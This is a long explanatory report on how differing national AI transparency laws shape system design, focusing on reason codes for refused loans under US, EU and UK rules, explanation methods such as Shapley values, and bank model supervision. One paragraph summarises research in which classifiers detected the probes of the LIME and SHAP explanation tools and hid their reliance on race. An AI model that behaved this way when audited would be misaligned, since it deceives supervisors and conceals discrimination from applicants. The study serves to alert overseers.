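# How differing national AI transparency rules shape the design of AI systems

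## What the rules ask for and how developers can respond

Transparency rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are laws and supervisory requirements that oblige organisations to give information about an AI system, its decisions or its output. For example, a lender may have to tell a refused applicant what counted against them, a company may have to tell customers that they are chatting with a machine, and a bank may have to show its supervisor how a model works. Most governments that regulate AI have adopted or proposed such rules, but they differ on who gets the information, how much they get, and in what form. A developer that sells one system in several countries therefore has to decide whether to build one version, build several, or keep the system out of some markets.

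The rules share a common reference point in the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, which 47 governments have endorsed. Under the transparency principle, as *AI Transparency and Explainability* (Giardini and Fischer, 2024) summarises it, organisations should help people understand AI in general, make them aware when they are dealing with it, and tell them which factors lie behind its output. National versions of that principle vary a good deal. *Two AI Transparency Concerns that Governments Should Align On* (Giardini, Fischer and Fritz, 2024) compared 11 rulebooks from seven jurisdictions. In mid-2024, transparency accounted for a quarter of the requirements in the bills of Argentina, Brazil, Canada and South Korea, 15 per cent in China and the European Union, and under 10 per cent in the United States. The Trump administration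 has since revoked the American executive order in the comparison, the Canadian bill died in January 2025, and South Korea's act is now law.

### Who receives the information

Sorting transparency duties by who receives the information is useful because the recipient largely determines what a developer has to build. There are four main recipients.

*SCITUS*, a compliance framework for Canada's AI rules (Etemad, 2026), sets out what Quebec's privacy statute, Law 25, requires of private companies. A company that makes an automated decision about someone must tell them, on request, which personal information it used and which factors led to the decision. It must also let them ask for a review by a person with the authority to overturn the decision. The software therefore has to store that information and be able to identify the factors afterwards.

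Professional users are people such as doctors, loan officers and recruiters who work with a system's output. The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, calls the organisation that develops a system and offers it under its own name the provider, and the organisation that uses it in its own work the deployer. Article 13 will require providers of high-risk systems (those in the categories with the heaviest duties, such as credit scoring) to give deployers instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. Under the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the original provider will also have to tell a company that takes over a system and becomes its provider about known limitations and failure modes.

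Supervisors want enough detail to check compliance. Article 11 of the AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation that lets national authorities and certification bodies judge whether the system meets the law. In Canada, a federal institution instead completes a 48-question questionnaire about an automated decision system, and the score places the system on one of four impact levels, each with its own duties.

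People who see AI output often have no dealings with the provider or the deployer. Someone who comes across a synthetic video on a social network, for example, has nobody to ask about it. The content itself therefore has to carry the information that AI made it, either as a label that people can see or hear or as a hidden mark that software can read. Article 50 of the AI Act and China's labelling rules of September 2025 both include such requirements.

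### One result, the whole system, or the bare fact of AI use

Transparency rules can require the same company to disclose its use of AI, explain its system, and explain individual results. A lender with a scoring model discloses its use of AI when it tells an applicant that software made the decision. It explains the system when it describes what data the model uses, how heavily each item generally weighs, and how often the model errs. It explains the result when it tells the applicant that two missed payments led to the refusal and that her income did not. Quebec's law treats disclosure and explanation differently, requiring a company to give notice of every automated decision but to explain the factors only to people who ask.

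Understanding a system does not guarantee understanding its results. *Get Your Act Together* (Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer, 2023), which compares the draft AI Act with technical research on explanation, gives the example of a linear regression, a formula that adds up weighted inputs. A skilled reader can follow the whole formula, but the weights will probably mean nothing to a layperson, so somebody still has to turn them into reasons.

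Neural networks are harder to explain because even experts cannot read the reasoning off the millions of values inside them. Developers usually use a separate tool to generate an explanation after the model has produced its output. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that these explanations can misstate what drove the model, and that different tools applied to the same data can give very different answers. An explanation taken directly from the workings of a simple model is faithful by design, but simple models are usually somewhat less accurate. A duty to explain each result can therefore affect which model developers choose, whereas they may be able to meet a duty to disclose AI use by adding a sentence to a form.

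Gyevnar and colleagues expect laypeople to need explanations they can follow and trust, and providers to care more about whether the explanation is objectively correct. A developer that writes one explanation for both groups may well fail to meet either group's needs.

### How two countries' rules can differ

Some duties add work without conflicting. Canada's federal questionnaire measures the general impact of an automated system, while Quebec requires a privacy assessment. An organisation under both regimes must complete both.

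Other rules set the same requirement at different thresholds. If one rule is strictest in every respect, a system that meets it satisfies them all, but often none is. Among the 2024 rulebooks, Brazil's bill required technical disclosure for every AI system but in little detail, whereas the AI Act required it only for high-risk systems and general-purpose models and listed exactly what to disclose. A provider that met the EU's list for its high-risk products would still have to make disclosures about all its other systems under Brazil's bill.

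Two regulators may want the same information in incompatible formats, with different headings, terms or forms. The European Union, for example, will let smaller companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which EU certification bodies must accept but regulators elsewhere need not. Developers can respond by producing the information in both formats, though this is tedious.

Two countries' rules truly contradict each other when one requires what the other forbids. No single product can then comply with both.

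To find out how often AI rules overlap or conflict within Canada, Etemad went line by line through the laws and policies of the federal government, Ontario, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia. For each obligation, Etemad recorded its content, its trigger, whom it binds, its deadline and how it is enforced, then compared the resulting 127 requirements across the five jurisdictions. Twenty-three overlapped, including notice of AI use, so one control could meet the same obligation in several places. Only two seemed to conflict, and an organisation can comply with both sides in each case. Federal rules suggest outside reviewers for higher-impact systems while Ontario stresses internal governance, and an organisation can have both. Quebec's law covers every automated decision that uses personal information, including minor ones for which the federal rules require little, so an organisation can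 follow the stricter rule.

The count needs some caution, partly because Etemad did the coding, works for the company behind the framework, and has an interest in finding that one set of controls can serve the whole country. The paper also gives a total of 47 federal requirements but lists seven areas whose totals add up to 57. A bigger problem is that the five regimes seldom apply to the same organisation. The federal directive covers federal institutions, Ontario's act covers public bodies in that province, and Quebec's law covers private companies. As of July 2026, British Columbia had only policy, and Ontario had not yet issued the regulations needed to put its AI provisions into operation. Etemad similarly attributes the lack of conflict to the youth of provincial AI regulation and to deliberate coordination among Canada's privacy commissioners. Neither condition holds between the EU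 and China, for example.

Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026), in *Who Governs the Machine?*, compared the EU and China with the United States and came to a much gloomier result. They studied the accounts and credentials through which AI agents and other software act inside companies. They compared EU, American and Chinese obligations in six areas of governance and graded the conflict in each area themselves. They graded most areas low or moderate and two "HIGH CONFLICT", one of which concerns a transparency duty. China requires AI services that can shape public opinion or mobilise society to file their algorithm mechanisms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, its internet regulator. Kurtz and Krawiecka consider this requirement "directly incompatible" with trade-secret protection in the EU and the US.

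That grade is based on legal texts and earlier commentary, with no example of a company caught between two orders, and it is probably too severe. Trade-secret law mainly protects owners against theft and leaks. It does not generally stop them from showing their own secrets to a regulator, and the AI Act itself will require providers to show authorities their technical documentation. A company that files in China risks exposing its methods, which may be reason enough to stay away, but it can usually obey both sets of rules. The rules do conflict when the secret belongs to someone else, such as a supplier whose licence forbids disclosure.

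Openness and secrecy can also conflict within one country. Etemad gives the hypothetical case of a federal system that sorts visa applications. The government's rules call for transparency about how the system makes decisions, but publishing the detailed criteria would help applicants game them. Etemad proposes publishing the system's purpose, overall statistics and appeal procedure while keeping the security-relevant features confidential.

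### Four responses

A developer can build a single global version that satisfies every market's rules. Etemad recommends something close to this, called "prudent compliance", in which the developer adopts every control that might apply because working out the exact legal minimum in each place costs more. Etemad estimates that a unified assessment takes six to eight weeks per system, against 12 to 16 weeks for separate ones, though the shorter figure rests on invented scenarios. The drawback is that users in lenient markets get the notices and labels required in strict ones, the company discloses more than local law requires, and a rule change in one country can mean a redesign for all. Copying only the strictest regime can still miss requirements found elsewhere, such as Quebec's notice for low-impact decisions. When companies apply EU rules worldwide in this way, the result is part of what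 scholars call the Brussels effect.

A regional version limits the extra duty to the market that imposes it, but the developer must then maintain and test two designs and have a reliable way to tell which users should get which. In Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026), a law student argues that large companies can afford a compliance team for each jurisdiction, while medium-sized ones must either limit where they operate or accept the legal risk. The post gives no figures to support this. Giardini and colleagues also expect small firms to bear the heaviest burden, and they warn that people who get used to disclosure in some settings may be worse at spotting AI where no rule requires disclosure.

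The least disruptive response is often to leave the software as it is and write new assessments, instructions or terms of use for each market. Etemad reports figures from 15 organisations, ten of them public bodies. Complying separately in each jurisdiction produced three to five sets of documents per system, with 60 to 70 per cent of the content in common. It cost $45,000 to $75,000 in outside expertise where staff could not do the work, and still missed 15 per cent of the requirements on average. Etemad does not explain how the 15 organisations were chosen, so these figures are rough.

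Developers can sometimes avoid a duty with a written statement. Under the amended AI Act, a provider that clearly specifies that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one does not have to hand over documentation to a company that changes it anyway. How much paperwork can achieve depends on who receives it. It can satisfy a supervisor and, up to a point, a professional user, but it cannot give a refused applicant the reasons for the decision if the system never recorded them, or put a hidden mark in an image.

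The last option is to withhold the product, or delay its release until the rules settle. Giardini and colleagues warned in 2024 that firms might find some requirements infeasible and stay out of a market, or launch only part of their range there, but they named no company that had done so. The developer then loses revenue, and residents can't use the product. Etemad adds that waiting may achieve nothing, because governments may never harmonise their rules. In the EU, however, companies that waited have gained time.

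### The EU's timetable

The AI Act applies in stages, and the Digital Omnibus changed the dates of several of them. The European Union explained in the preamble that technical standards, national authorities and certification arrangements were late, and that the burden on companies had become heavier than expected. The table follows the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The earlier dates for high-risk systems come from the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) and, for regulated products, from FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026).

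| Date | What starts to apply | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50: telling people about AI and marking its output | Same |
| 2 December 2026 | Article 50(2), on hidden marks, for generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in products regulated under Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 |

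Providers of image, video, audio and text generators got four extra months for products already on sale, and that period has just ended. Lenders and their suppliers got 16 extra months, and makers of medical software got an extra year.

The European Union applies its high-risk duties to systems already in service when the duties start only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities are the exception and must comply by 2 August 2030. A private lender that puts a scoring model into service in November 2027 can therefore keep using it after the duties start in December without meeting them, although data protection and consumer credit law still apply. This gives companies a reason to launch early and avoid significant redesigns, even those that would make a model easier to explain.

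## Explaining a refused loan

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit, and the two leading European judgments on explaining automated decisions concern credit scores. Lending therefore has the longest record of how transparency rules affect model design.

Suppose a lender uses the same simple model in the United States, the EU and the UK. Every applicant starts with 700 points and needs 580 to pass. The model deducts one point for each percentage point of card utilisation (the share of their credit card limits that applicants are using) and 12 points for each recent credit inquiry (a check on their file by a lender they applied to). It also deducts half a point for each month by which their credit history falls short of 60 months. An applicant with 85 per cent utilisation, five recent inquiries and 18 months of history loses 85, 60 and 21 points. That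 leaves her with 534, so the lender refuses the loan.

### Several true answers

A reason code is a short statement of a factor that counted against a person in a scored decision. To pick the most important factors, a lender has to compare the applicant with somebody, and which factors it picks depends on whom it chooses for the comparison.

| | Card utilisation | Recent inquiries | Credit history | Score |
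|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 85% | 5 | 18 months | 534 |
| Reference applicant A | 30% | 1 | 80 months | 658 |
| Points behind A | 55 | 48 | 21 | 124 |
| Reference applicant B | 60% | 0 | 60 months | 640 |
| Points behind B | 25 | 60 | 21 | 106 |

The main reason for the refusal is high utilisation when the refused applicant is compared with applicant A, and the number of inquiries when the comparison is with applicant B. Both answers are correct. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, point out that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else, and often leave the alternative unstated. When an applicant does this, the lender has to guess which comparison they mean.

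A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the result to change, so it needs no reference applicant. The applicant needed 46 more points, and utilisation of 39 per cent would have been enough. One inquiry instead of five would also have been enough, giving a score of 582. A longer credit history alone would not, since it could add only 21 points. A smaller change to each of the first two factors, to 60 per cent utilisation and three inquiries, would have brought her to 583. The lender still has to choose among these. The 39 per cent figure is probably the most useful, because she can pay down a card but can only wait for old inquiries to drop out of the count.

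### The United States: principal reasons

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires lenders to explain refusals. Under the Act's detailed rules, Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers, a lender has 30 days from a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either give specific reasons in writing, including the principal ones, or tell her that she can ask for them within 60 days. Telling her that she failed to reach a qualifying score is expressly insufficient, so a letter that gave only her score of 534 and the qualifying score of 580 would break the rule.

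The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons relate only to factors the system actually scored. The lender must disclose every principal reason, even if its link to creditworthiness looks odd, as in the commentary's example of the age of a car. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

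A lender whose model uses only card utilisation, recent inquiries and length of credit history could therefore comply by listing all three. The choice of reference applicant hardly matters for this model, because all the factors fit in the letter, but for a model with 300 factors it determines which four the lender reports.

Under the commentary, the lender can measure how far the applicant's points on each factor fall below the average, either for people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark or for all applicants. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. Suppose that people who just pass lose on average 70 points for utilisation, 36 for inquiries and 4 for a short history, which gives a score of 590. Applicant A, who was refused, is 15, 24 and 17 points behind them on these factors, so inquiries come first and utilisation comes last. If her points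 happen to match the average for all applicants, utilisation comes first. Two lenders with identical models could therefore list her reasons in different orders and both comply.

Many lenders combine a model with human judgment, and the refusal letter must then give reasons from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passes the score and a loan officer refuses her, the letter must give the officer's reasons. If her score is borderline and the officer then refuses her, the letter must draw on both the score and the officer's reasons. The software therefore has to record which stage produced the refusal. A separate statute, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, also requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it, but those factors do not count as the reasons for the refusal.

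### The withdrawn circulars

The bureau published two policy statements on how these rules apply to complex models. In Circular 2022-03, it said that a lender cannot excuse a missing or vague explanation by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. The bureau returned to the subject the next year (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB revisits adverse action notice requirements when using artificial intelligence*, 2023). In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it told lenders not to rely on the checklist of reasons in its sample forms if those reasons do not accurately and specifically describe the decision. It also objected to overly broad reasons. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of particular purchases, for example, would probably have to write something more informative than "purchasing history".

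The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents that day, and the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the bureau might reinstate some after a review. According to the consumer-law centre NCLC's *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau's notice did not question the content of any of the 67.

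Much of that content survives in the regulation itself, which has no exemption for complex models. Circulars are only policy statements, and according to the law firm Skadden's *CFPB applies adverse action notification requirement* (2024), the passage on sample forms kept close to Regulation B, while other parts signalled higher expectations for AI models. The withdrawal removed those higher expectations. Under the regulation's appendix, as copied on CustomsMobile and checked in August 2026, lenders still cannot just tick the closest reason on the form if it is not the factor they used. A lender that looks only at bank references has to write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

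The bureau amended Regulation B in 2026, with effect from 21 July. The law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes, which concern discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, the discouragement of applicants, and special lending programmes, but lists none to refusal notices. Federal enforcement will probably be lighter, since Cooley describes the amendments as part of a wider retreat from fair-lending supervision, but applicants can still sue lenders under the Act.

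### The EU: SCHUFA and the meaning of a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

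Refused borrowers may be unable to get an explanation when one company calculates the credit score and another decides on the loan. A German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, faced this problem when a lender refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

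In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected the argument. The CJEU (2023) held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a consumer loan when the score is too low. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. It did not rule on whether SCHUFA could keep its weights secret.

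The reasoning depends heavily on that finding about banks' behaviour, according to a commentary on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023). The same score could count as a decision at one bank and only as an input at another. If a credit bureau supplied the 534 in the worked example and the pass mark of 580 settled the matter, the bureau would have made the decision and would owe the explanation. If the bank regularly approved people below 580 after looking at their income, the bureau probably would not. Bureaus therefore have a reason to ask how customers use their scores, and to build products that can produce an explanation for each person scored.

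### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and trade secrets

In the next case, a mobile phone operator refused a woman, CK, a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. An Austrian court found in 2019 that the company had not explained its score adequately. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her pointed to very good credit standing, which contradicted the rating.

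When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a Vienna court asked an expert what the company would have to hand over. The expert's list included the data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to supply a list of other scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its explanation.

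The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) confirmed a right to an explanation, which scholars had disputed for years because the phrase appears only in the GDPR's preamble. A company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to a person's data to reach the result. Sending a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation does not meet that duty, and the complexity of the processing does not excuse the company from it. The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, the national court could find it sufficient to give a counterfactual explanation, telling the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. The company also had to explain why the result it sent CK differed from the one the phone operator received.

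If the company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the interests case by case. The CJEU ruled against an Austrian provision that generally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret, because a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance.

Counterfactuals reveal something about a model's weights. Suppose the lender tells the refused applicant that she would have passed with 39 per cent utilisation, or with one inquiry but not with two. Removing four inquiries is then worth at least as much as cutting utilisation by 46 points, and removing three is worth less. If the model is linear, each inquiry counts for between 11.5 and 15.3 points of utilisation, and the true figure is 12. A competitor who collected a few dozen such letters could probably reconstruct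 this model. Reconstructing one with hundreds of interacting factors would take far more letters, and under the Court's procedure a lender can argue the point in private. American lenders seldom face this problem because they need only name the factors.

### Article 86 and changes under way

Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. When a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, such as a credit score, anyone significantly affected can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The EU training text *Transparency towards Stakeholders* describes Article 86 as a safeguard for cases that the GDPR does not cover. It also describes the safeguard as narrower, because the deployer does not have to explain the logic behind the decision.

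That description is right about the depth of the explanation, but Article 86 also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI, whereas Article 22 covers only those based solely on automated processing. If a loan officer considers the 534 along with payslips and refuses the loan, the applicant may have no right under Article 22 but could still ask about the role of the score under Article 86. The GDPR applies to the worked example however the formula was written, but the Act might not if the lender's staff wrote it by hand, since the Act does not cover systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people.

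Lenders have a further duty under the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess creditworthiness, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic involved, and for a review by a person. These rights apply even if the decision was not solely automated, so a lender gains little by adding a token human reviewer.

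Article 22 might change. In late 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR, separate from the AI Act amendments that took effect in July 2026. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) argued that the GDPR amendments would end Article 22's status as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that member states had dropped the proposal from their first compromise draft. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed position on 21 October. Negotiations with the other institutions come next, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until those end, the present text and the two judgments remain the law.

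### The United Kingdom: safeguards instead of a prohibition

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A lender may now make significant decisions entirely by automated means on almost any lawful basis, including its legitimate interests. Tight restrictions remain only for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnic origin.

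In return, the lender must give the applicant information about the decision, let her make representations and contest it, and let her obtain human intervention. These safeguards apply if no person had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. In judging that, the lender must consider how far it relied on profiling. Ministers can refine the safeguards by regulation.

British law does not specify what the information about the decision must contain. People can still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved, and British courts may take account of the two European judgments, although both came after Brexit and do not bind them. It is therefore unclear whether a credit bureau's score is itself a decision under the new articles. A cautious lender would probably follow the Dun & Bradstreet ruling in the UK too, since it needs the same software for its EU customers.

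### Which answer fits which law

The table applies the three sets of rules to the refused applicant. The British column involves the most guesswork, because courts have not yet interpreted the new articles.

| Answer to the applicant | United States | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You scored 534 and needed 580" | Expressly insufficient | Insufficient, as it does not tell her which data counted | Probably insufficient |
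| "Card utilisation, recent inquiries, length of history" | Sufficient | Probably too thin, as it does not tell her how the data counted | Possibly sufficient |
| "Utilisation of 39% would have passed" | Insufficient alone, as it leaves out inquiries | Possibly sufficient, by the Court's own suggestion | Probably helpful, not expressly required |
| The full formula | Not required | Insufficient alone if complex | Not expressly required |

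No single row works everywhere, but the answers do not conflict, so a lender could send one letter in all three markets. It would list the three factors in order, state that each counted against the applicant, give the 39 per cent figure, and explain how to ask for a review by a person. American customers would get more than their law requires. The main risk is that an applicant could read the counterfactual as a promise. If she pays her cards down to 39 per cent but opens another account in the meantime, the model may refuse her again. The letter should therefore state that the figure assumes nothing else changes.

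### Reason codes for a non-linear model

The sums so far were easy because the model is additive, meaning that each factor takes away the same number of points whatever the others are. Many lenders use models in which factors interact. Suppose the model takes away another 30 points when utilisation is above 80 per cent and there are at least four inquiries. The applicant's score falls to 504, which puts her 154 points behind applicant A. Subtracting the factors one by one no longer shows how much each contributed, because neither utilisation nor inquiries would trigger the extra penalty alone.

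The usual solution for credit models comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who in 1953 proposed a fair way to divide a team's winnings among its members.

1. Start from the reference applicant's data and score.
2. Replace one factor at a time with the refused applicant's value, and record how many points the score drops at each step.
3. Repeat this for every possible order of the factors.
4. Average each factor's drops over all the orders.

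Three factors can change in six possible orders. Only the order of utilisation and inquiries matters here, because whichever changes second triggers the 30-point penalty.

| Order of replacement | Utilisation | Inquiries | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation before inquiries (three orders) | 55 | 78 | 21 |
| Inquiries before utilisation (three orders) | 85 | 48 | 21 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 70 | 63 | 21 |

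The three values add up to 154, the whole gap, and split the penalty equally between the two factors that caused it. The lender then ranks the factors and sends the applicant the reasons attached to the highest values. Against applicant B the values are 40, 75 and 21, so inquiries come first, which means a lender using Shapley values still has to choose a comparison.

In practice lenders compare the applicant with a whole group and average the results. For an additive model, this gives the difference between her points on each factor and the group's average, which is the same calculation as in the American commentary. Shapley values therefore extend a method that the bureau already accepts. This is a good argument for using them in American refusal letters, although the commentary does not mention them.

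Three factors can be replaced or kept in eight combinations, but 300 factors allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Software for general models therefore estimates the averages from a sample, so two runs can give slightly different values. An algorithm called TreeSHAP quickly finds exact values for models that consist of many decision trees, which are common in lending.

Correlated data cause a subtler problem, because replacing factors one at a time creates applicants who could not exist, such as someone with no credit cards and 85 per cent card utilisation. The model may behave strangely on these applicants because its training data contained no such cases. One remedy is to fill in the remaining factors with values that are realistic given the ones already fixed. However, this method can assign some of the blame to a factor the model never used, because that factor is correlated with one it did use. An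 American lender should avoid the method for refusal letters, where the reasons must relate only to factors actually scored.

Lenders also have to decide how to group the data. Suppose the model uses three monthly readings of card utilisation instead of one, and they account for 20, 18 and 17 of the 55 points in the additive version. Each reading then ranks below inquiries, which have 48 points, so the letter would list inquiries first. Lenders can avoid this by assigning related inputs to one reason and adding up their values before ranking the reasons.

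To find a counterfactual, software searches for a small change to the applicant's data that moves the score past the mark. With the extra penalty, utilisation of 39 per cent still brings the applicant to exactly 580, because the change also removes the penalty. The interaction raised her reason codes against applicant A from 55 and 48 to 70 and 63, but did not change her counterfactual. For models with many interactions, the search may return several very different changes. Developers usually rule out any that the applicant cannot make, such as becoming younger.

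### Building models whose reasons make sense

A reason for refusing a loan can accurately reflect how the model works and still make no sense. If the training data contain a few reliable borrowers with seven credit inquiries, a flexible model may score seven inquiries better than five. A lender could then cite the number of inquiries when refusing an applicant who would have been approved with more. Similar problems occur with income, missed payments and length of credit history.

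Lenders prevent this with monotonic constraints, which force the score to move in only one direction as a factor increases. Developers choose the direction for each factor before training. An extra inquiry, for example, can lower the score or leave it unchanged but never raise it. In a model made of decision trees, the training software discards any split of the data that would give the group with more inquiries a higher score, and it limits later splits so that they cannot reverse that order.

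The constraint helps with both kinds of explanation. A refused applicant can be sure that fewer inquiries will not hurt her, and the search for a counterfactual can go in the obvious direction. But the constraint does not suit every factor. People who never use their cards may be riskier than people who use them a little, so a rule that lower utilisation is always better would misprice them. A lender can treat unused cards as a separate factor and apply the constraint only to people who use their cards.

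Developers can go further and restrict interactions. A generalised additive model scores each factor on its own curve and adds up the points. These points can be read directly from the model, so they need not be estimated afterwards. Traditional scorecards work similarly but more crudely, giving a fixed number of points for each band of values, such as 60 to 79 per cent utilisation.

### How well the tools work

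Independent tests of explanation tools on lending data have produced mixed results. The most relevant is *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), by the research organisation FinRegLab with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford University. It examined tools from seven technology companies, and open-source tools, on credit models of varying complexity. It tested whether the factors a tool named really drove the model's predictions, whether different tools named the same factors, and whether the information would help an applicant qualify later. Some tools identified the important factors reliably, but none was best on every test, and the results depended on how analysts set up and interpreted the tool. A lender therefore has to test a tool on its own model rather than rely on the tool's reputation.

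Explanation tools often disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han, Gu and colleagues (2022) applied six methods to the same models, including some trained on a public data set of 1,000 German loan applicants. The methods often differed over which factors mattered most, and data scientists said in interviews that they settled such differences with ad hoc rules of thumb. Some of this disagreement is legitimate, since the methods may be using different comparisons, like those with applicants A and B, but a refused applicant cannot tell legitimate disagreement from a mistake.

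Tools that probe a model with altered data can also be manipulated. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard, Jia and colleagues (2020) built models that decided entirely on a sensitive trait such as race, but switched to a harmless rule whenever they detected the unnatural inputs that LIME and SHAP generate. The tools then reported innocuous factors as the cause. The test doesn't show that lenders do this, but it shows that a dishonest one could, which gives supervisors a reason to examine the model itself as well as the explanations. If the model were simple enough to read, they could see the trick.

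### Does explainability cost accuracy?

Gyevnar and colleagues take the common view that simple models are usually somewhat less accurate than complex ones. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, disputes this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She argues that the difference in accuracy is often not significant when the data comes in neat columns with meaningful labels, as in credit files, and developers have prepared it well. She also argues that a separate explanation of a complex model must sometimes be wrong, because one that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary.

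In 2018 FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit scores, released data on home-equity credit lines and invited researchers to build models and explain them. Most entrants were expected to explain a black-box model, but Rudin's team built one that combines the data into a few readable sub-scores, such as one for missed payments, and adds them up. It performed about as well as the black-box models the team tried, and FICO gave the team a recognition award.

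Broader comparisons provide evidence on the other side. *Benchmarking State-of-the-Art Classification Algorithms for Credit Scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) tested 41 methods on eight credit data sets. Several predicted defaults significantly better than logistic regression, the industry's standard simple model, and combinations of different kinds of model did especially well. Small gains can be valuable to a lender, since cutting the default rate on 50,000 loans from 4.2 to 4.0 per cent means 100 fewer defaults.

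These findings conflict less than they appear to. Logistic regression is a weak representative of explainable models, because additive models with curves and tree models with monotonic constraints can capture much of what it misses. FICO's data consisted of 23 summary measures designed by specialists, which left little for a black-box model to add. Flexible models probably have a larger advantage on raw data such as years of bank transactions, where nobody has worked out the useful summaries in advance. Rudin is probably right about conventional credit files, but her case is much less clear for raw transaction data.

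A lender can settle the matter for its own customers by training a constrained model and an unconstrained one on the same past loans, then comparing their defaults at the same approval rate on later loans excluded from training. If the gap is small, the constrained model is the better choice in all three markets. If it is large, the lender has to weigh the unconstrained model's extra profit against the cost of wrong explanations. In the United States, a letter that names the wrong factors is a violation even if the model's predictions are accurate.

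## Bank models and their supervisors

Banks use models to price loans, detect fraud and estimate potential losses, so a bad model can harm the bank as well as its customers. Supervisors, the public authorities that inspect banks, therefore expect a bank to show that it understands, tests and limits its important models. Banks call this work model risk management.

Supervisors need a different explanation from the one a lender must give a refused borrower. They want to know how the whole model behaves, and a bank can show them its full documentation because they employ people who can understand it and must keep it confidential. But a bank can't hand over information it never received, a growing problem now that banks buy models from technology companies.

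### The life of a bank model

Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which business customers will default within a year. It first enters the model in an inventory of those it uses or is developing, and decides how much scrutiny the model needs. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), that depends on the model's complexity and assumptions, how much business relies on it, and its purpose. A model behind €5 billion of lending needs far closer attention than one that forecasts a branch's demand for cash.

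The developers document the data they chose, the assumptions they made and the tests they ran. People who did not build the model then validate it, usually before anyone uses it. They check whether its design makes sense and compare its predictions with what happened. American regulators call this work "effective challenge", and expect the validators to have the expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing to get it changed.

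The bank continues to monitor the model once it is in use. If the model predicted 120 defaults among 6,000 loans and 171 occurred, the bank might multiply every predicted risk by 1.43 until the developers recalibrate the model. The bank also limits how the model is used. A model trained on loans to established companies may be unreliable for start-ups, so the bank would forbid that use or test it separately.

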